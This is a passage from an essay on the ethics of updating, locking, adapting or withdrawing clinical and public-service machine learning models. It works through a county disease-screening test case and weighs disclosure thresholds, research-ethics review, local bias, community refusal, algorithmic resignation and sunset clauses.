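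The problem is worst for experienced users, because they have learned when to trust the model and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people and models working together did much worse after an update, then gradually recovered. If users don't know what changed, they may take longer to recover and make more mistakes.

A critic might call this a double standard, since doctors also change their minds and medical guidelines change every few years. Hatherley replies that doctors can answer questions about why they changed their minds, that a small update can drastically alter a model's outputs, and that one model can affect millions of decisions. Hatherley also accepts that unexplained changes do harm outside AI. For example, shifting advice on protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic confused doctors and made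 them distrustful. The reply is persuasive about models, but it also means that an agency should explain a new guideline as carefully as a new version of a model.

Suppliers could try three remedies. Software could generate an explanation that compares the two versions' treatment of similar patients, though it would only approximate the real reasons and might reassure users wrongly. "Update cards" could list changes in accuracy, training data and known biases, but they describe the model in general, not the case in front of the doctor, and nobody could keep up with them if the model changed every other day. Suppliers could also choose updates with a high compatibility score:

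compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version is correct for 800 of 1,000 patients and the new version is correct for 850, including 760 of the original 800. The score is 760/800 = 0.95. The update corrects 90 errors and makes 40 new ones on patients for whom staff had good reason to trust the model. If most of those 40 belong to one small group, the score won't show it. Insisting on a very high score would also block updates that help more people than they harm.

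In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) reject three simple policies. Telling users about every change would overload them, telling them nothing would leave them relying on outdated experience, and stopping all updates would leave the model less suited to its patients as they change. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose disclosure thresholds based on how much a change matters to each kind of user. At Clinic B, a correction that changed 30% to 7% would go to every doctor, while one that changed 7.0% to 7.1% would go only into the technical log.

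The scheme depends on someone having kept the right records. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that information about an update may not exist, may be in a document that staff can't reach in time, or may be too technical to use. They illustrate their scheme with a medical example but don't test it, so choosing thresholds remains a matter of judgement.

### Routine practice or research on people

Hospitals need ethics review for research on patients but usually not for ordinary care. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, argue that continuous learning belongs with research:

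1. Training a model on patients' data before launch is research.
2. Continuous learning after launch is essentially the same process.
3. It serves mainly to produce knowledge that helps other patients, since a locked version (one that doesn't change between approved releases) would usually serve the present patient equally well.
4. Therefore, it is research, and the patients whose data it uses are research subjects.

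They add that manufacturers have a motive to use the system on more patients, especially those with rare conditions, whose data are valuable. Patients might also undergo extra tests just to supply training data. They make an exception for a device that learns from one person for that person's benefit alone, such as an implant that predicts its owner's seizures.

The strongest opposing view comes from supporters of "learning healthcare systems", in which hospitals study their own care as they provide it. They think oversight should depend on an activity's risks and burdens, whatever its label. Quality improvement is a narrower version of this idea that covers changes meant to improve care in one place without producing general findings. Sparrow and colleagues concede that "quality improvement" is a more plausible description when a model learns only from one site for that site's patients.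 They still resist using the description as a general rule, because the learning carries risk and changes the relationship between patients and the people who run the system.

Premise 3 is weakest for simple local adjustments. Clinic B's intercept of −1.69 is useless to other hospitals, so calculating it from existing records looks like quality improvement. Fine-tuning a commercial product on data pooled from fifty hospitals, or withholding scores at random to obtain cleaner training data, looks much more like research.

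With pooled learning, a shared update may also make the model worse for some of the patients who supplied data for it, and for people like them. Sparrow and colleagues hold that asking patients to accept burdens for such an update uses them merely as a means. Hospitals can avoid this by testing an update on each group before release, if the groups are large enough.

Review needn't make every update impractical. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that review boards could sometimes waive consent or accept it orally, and that manufacturers could let a few devices learn under research rules before releasing the results to the others. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) match the amount of review to how close a system is to affecting people. Their framework grew out of device rules that distinguish studies that affect patients' care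 from evidence gathering that doesn't affect patients. By that test, running an updated alert silently needs less review than showing its scores to doctors to learn what happens. Eto and colleagues report that more than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework. Their evidence covers uptake and reviewers' confidence, but not whether research subjects are safer.

In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) also make oversight depend on risk. They sort medical AI into standard, innovative and experimental use, and ask for research ethics approval and closer human supervision as the risk rises. Under this approach, a small correction within tested limits could be standard use, while a model that rewrote itself every night would need far more scrutiny.

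### Local data and past injustice

A model that learns from local data can reflect risks, habits and speech that a national model misses. Hatherley and Sparrow note that this could help minorities who rarely appear in the original training data. For some communities, adaptation is also a matter of control, as with Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser. Supporters conclude that adapting a model to a community is a way of respecting that community.

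But local records also contain the decisions of local institutions. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications. The school trained it on earlier admissions, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, much as the staff had. Fitting the program more closely to local records would have made it reproduce the staff's prejudice more accurately.

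Whether retraining a model on local data copies an injustice depends largely on who determines the outcome it learns to predict. A hospital decides whom to test, but not whose kidneys fail. A school decides whom to admit, and public authorities decide which children enter foster care. When the outcome is a decision, retraining on newer local data teaches the model what officials now do, which may differ from what residents need.

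Even with accurate records, choosing what to predict remains a problem. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who defines good workers as those who are rarely late. If poorer people live further from work, that definition counts against them even if they do the job better. Residents could reasonably want a say in what the model predicts before anyone fine-tunes it.

Adapting a model to a community may do nothing for minorities within it. A model trained on one town's records can work well only for the town's majority, just as a national model can work well only for the country's. The people it serves poorly may not form a group that discrimination law recognises. They could be residents of a new housing estate, or people whose records come from another health system.

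### A test case

Suppose a county health service uses a model to choose which residents a nurse should call in for a check. Each year 200 residents develop a serious but treatable disease. Of these, 190 belong to the main population and 10 to a small group that has recently moved to the area. Nurses choosing without the model would find 60% of cases in each group. The model finds 80% in the main population every year, but in the small group it finds 70% in the first year, then 60%, 50% and 40% in the next three years.

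By the fourth year, the county has four options, which all lead to the same number of needless checks. The supplier could make the update in the table.

| Option in year four | Cases found in main population (of 190) | Cases found in small group (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool as it is | 152 | 4 | 156 |
| Install the update | 148 | 7 | 155 |
| Switch the tool off for everybody | 114 | 6 | 120 |
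| Switch it off for the small group only | 152 | 6 | 158 |

These figures are long-run averages, which the county wouldn't know. With ten cases a year, a fall from 7 to 4 could easily be chance.

### Locking the model until re-approval

Reviewers approve a particular version of a model after seeing tests of it, and they haven't seen tests of a changed version. Patients shouldn't bear risks that nobody independent has checked, so the model should stay as it is until reviewers approve a new version. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that learned from a true but misleading pattern in its data that patients with asthma were at low risk. A model that keeps learning could pick up a similar error after approval. They also point out that an attacker who feeds false data to a locked model can corrupt individual outputs, but with a learning model the damage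 can extend to every later patient.

The reply is that the people a model serves change even when the model doesn't, so an old approval is also evidence about a situation that no longer exists. In the test case, locking protects the main population from a bad update, but the delay harms the small group. Compared with nurses working alone, the locked tool misses one extra case in that group in year three and two in year four. A lock is easier to defend if reviewers act within months and the county can restrict the tool in the meantime.

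### Adapting under a plan

Supporters of planned adaptation point out that changing a model and leaving it alone both carry risks. If reviewers agree in advance on the permitted changes, the tests and the limits, patients get some protection from both kinds of risk. Ferrario and Hatherley favour a similar approach, in which users are told when a permitted change is large enough to matter.

However, the people who write the plan may not foresee which group the model will fail, and those who check compliance may work for the manufacturer. Critics of the FDA's early proposals objected to the agency's suggestion that manufacturers could monitor their own systems, and Hatherley and Sparrow sympathise with these critics.

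In the test case, the update finds four fewer cases in the main population and three more in the small group, which lowers the total from 156 to 155. The county would reject the update under a plan that judged updates by the total number of cases found, but might accept it under a plan that required acceptable results in each group. Someone who counts every case equally will narrowly oppose the update, while someone who gives extra weight to the worst-served people will support it, and can point out that the tool would still find 78% of cases in the main population and 70% in the small group. The county has to choose between these views when it writes the plan.

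### Stopping unless somebody shows a benefit

Here the dispute is over the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce evidence and what happens if nobody can. The case for placing it on the operator is as follows:

1. Those who expose others to a risk should show that the risk is worth taking.
2. People usually haven't chosen to have a model score them, and they lack the records to prove that it harms them.
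3. The operator has the records, or can collect them.
4. Therefore, the operator should stop using the model unless it can show a benefit.

The best reply is that the fallback also exposes people to risk, and often nobody has tested it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The judges in the study had an algorithm's advice, so it doesn't show how they would do without one, but the results make it hard to assume that human judgement is safe until proved otherwise. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who don't always give patients completely accurate or unbiased information before surgery.

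In the test case, the county can show a clear benefit for residents as a whole. If it has to show one for every group, the small group's ten cases a year won't provide enough evidence for a long time. Switching off the tool for everybody for that reason would mean missing 36 more cases a year in total. Switching it off only for the small group would apply the same burden of proof with far less harm.

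### Letting the affected community decide

Statisticians can estimate how many cases each option finds, but not how much residents mind a needless visit or official use of their records. The people who live with the results have the best claim to judge that. According to this argument, their say is meaningful only if they can refuse the tool as well as comment on it.

Writers on refusal have developed this position furthest. Johnson and colleagues contrast repair "from above", by organisations that own or oversee a system, with refusal "from below", by the people it affects. They trace refusal from the Luddites, English workers who resisted new machinery, to Amazon drivers who put stickers over the cameras that monitored them. They also cite Benjamin's work on Indigenous refusal and on research subjects who declined to take part in new biotechnologies. In this tradition, refusing can shift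 power towards people who had little say in the design. But a person scored by an agency often can't opt out alone, so refusal has to be collective.

The difficulty is deciding who counts as the community. If all residents vote and the small group casts a twentieth of the votes, the main population can outvote it and keep a tool that works well for the main population. If the small group can veto the whole programme, it can stop the programme from finding 38 cases a year in the main population. Letting the group veto only the tool's use on its own members would avoid both results. But those members may disagree, and the group's spokespeople may not represent those most at risk.

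A veto makes most sense where residents object to a system's purpose, as they may with predictive policing. In the health service, most people in the small group presumably want the disease found, and they might rather have the system repaired than veto it.

### Algorithmic resignation

Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, offer an alternative to using a model everywhere or nowhere. Under what they call algorithmic resignation, an organisation deliberately withholds a model's help in certain situations, for a time or for good, and leaves the decision to people. The software itself enforces the limit. An organisation would set its criteria in advance, including:

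- how uncertain the model is, and whether the case resembles its training data;
- how skilled the user is, since a junior doctor may need more help than a senior one;
- which laws, professional rules and internal policies apply.

A milder form leaves the output visible but adds a warning or suggests a manual check. Bhatt and Sargeant prefer such nudges when withholding a tool from some staff would be too severe or unfair to them.

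In the test case, resignation for the small group finds the most cases, 158, and takes nothing from anyone else. It requires the county to know who belongs to the group, which may mean collecting sensitive data, and it requires nurses who can still choose patients well without the tool. Residents in the group might resent getting a different service, so the county would have to explain that the ordinary service currently works better for them than the tool.

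Handing a decision to a person doesn't necessarily improve it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes responding to concerns about an algorithm's failings by adding a human to the process as a trap. Resignation would do harm if the nurses found only 3 of the group's 10 cases. It also leaves power with the organisation. Bhatt and Sargeant recommend resignation partly for its savings, legal protection and effect on reputation, and an organisation with these motives might withdraw a model where lawsuits are likely but keep it where the people it fails are unlikely to complain.

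### Conditions for stopping

Supporters of these five approaches reach different conclusions, but they all treat the same facts as relevant to stopping. They disagree mainly about who judges those facts and what happens when the facts are uncertain.

| Condition | Common ground | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of harm | Grave or permanent harm justifies stopping sooner | How much harm to a few people outweighs benefits to many |
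| Possibility of repair | A quick, tested repair weakens the case for a lasting halt | Whether the model may run in the meantime, and who decides that the repair has worked |
| Quality of the fallback | Somebody must be able to make the decisions without the model | Whether the operator must show that the fallback is better before stopping |
| Uncertainty | The operator should collect results for each group | What to do when the group is too small for a clear answer |
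| Legitimacy of the purpose | Accuracy can't justify a model with an unacceptable purpose | Whether regulators, elected officials or the affected people decide what is acceptable |

An operator can wait longer for better evidence when the harm from errors can be reversed. A benefit office can pay a wrongly delayed claim with interest, but a late diagnosis can do permanent damage. In the test case, five years of data would cover 50 cases in the small group and narrow the 95% margin of error to about 14 percentage points. If the tool really finds only 4 in 10 cases, about ten more of the group's cases would be missed during those five years than with nurses alone.

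The county can act sensibly before it has that evidence. Suppose it doesn't know whether the tool now finds 4 or 7 of the group's ten cases, when nurses would find 6. Leaving the tool on costs two cases a year if the answer is 4, and switching it off for the group costs one if the answer is 7. If p is the probability that the answer is 4, switching off for the group is better when

2p > 1 − p

that is, when p is above one-third. The county therefore doesn't need proof, or even a better than even chance, that the tool is failing the group. A halt for everybody would need much stronger reasons, because it would certainly cost the main population 38 cases a year.

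Unlike the other conditions, a lack of legitimacy can't be offset by better figures. If the county secretly used the health tool to find residents for immigration enforcement, finding more cases of disease wouldn't make that use acceptable. The county could stop the enforcement use and keep the health service, unless residents had lost so much trust that they no longer came for checks.

### People who rely on the model

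A halt harms people too, though they are often harder to identify. The 38 residents whose disease nurses would miss without the tool wouldn't know it could have been caught, so they are unlikely to protest. People the tool fails may also be unaware, but critics can examine its errors. Public debate about a halt can therefore give too little weight to the benefits residents would lose.

Chappidi and Singh argue that abandoning a system is neither good nor bad in itself, and can be undesirable if the system is well designed and beneficial. They cite a study of public attitudes in which people didn't want technology to be the answer to everything but feared missing out on the benefits of systems that nobody built. Someone who uses speech recognition in a minority language could suddenly lose access to a service if the operator withdrew the software because it performed poorly for another dialect.

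One might answer that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the tool's errors count for more than the cases that only the tool would find. This distinction matters less for a public service that has a duty to look for the disease, because the service is responsible for the foreseeable results whether it chooses the tool or the nurses. It matters more when the model leads officials to impose something on people, such as a fraud investigation.

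An operator can reduce the harm of a planned halt by keeping the model running for the people it still helps. In an emergency, the operator may have to stop the model first and limit the harm afterwards.

### The case for sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes permission to use a model expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The argument for one is that communities change, so the evidence behind an approval weakens with age. An operator that finds the model convenient has little reason to review the approval, and the people the model fails may be few or unaware of the failure. A fixed end date forces a decision even without a scandal or lawsuit.

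Opponents can reply that a useful model might lapse because an office missed a deadline or couldn't afford the tests, which is most likely in small communities. Renewal can also become a formality once nobody remembers how to work without the model. A better clause would require the operator to test the fallback before the expiry date, allow a short extension if the tests are late, and let reviewers renew the model for some groups and not others. It could also give the affected groups a formal role in renewal, so that the community has some authority but no group can veto everybody else's service.

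The period before each renewal must be long enough to gather evidence. With a two-year clause, the county would have about 20 cases from the small group in each period. On average, the tool would have found 13 in the first period and 9 in the second, a difference that could still be due to chance. With that evidence, the tool would continue for everybody if the clause required proof of harm, but would stop for the small group and continue for the rest if it required proof of benefit in each group. A renewal date only guarantees that someone reviews the evidence, so the clause must also state who bears the burden of proof.
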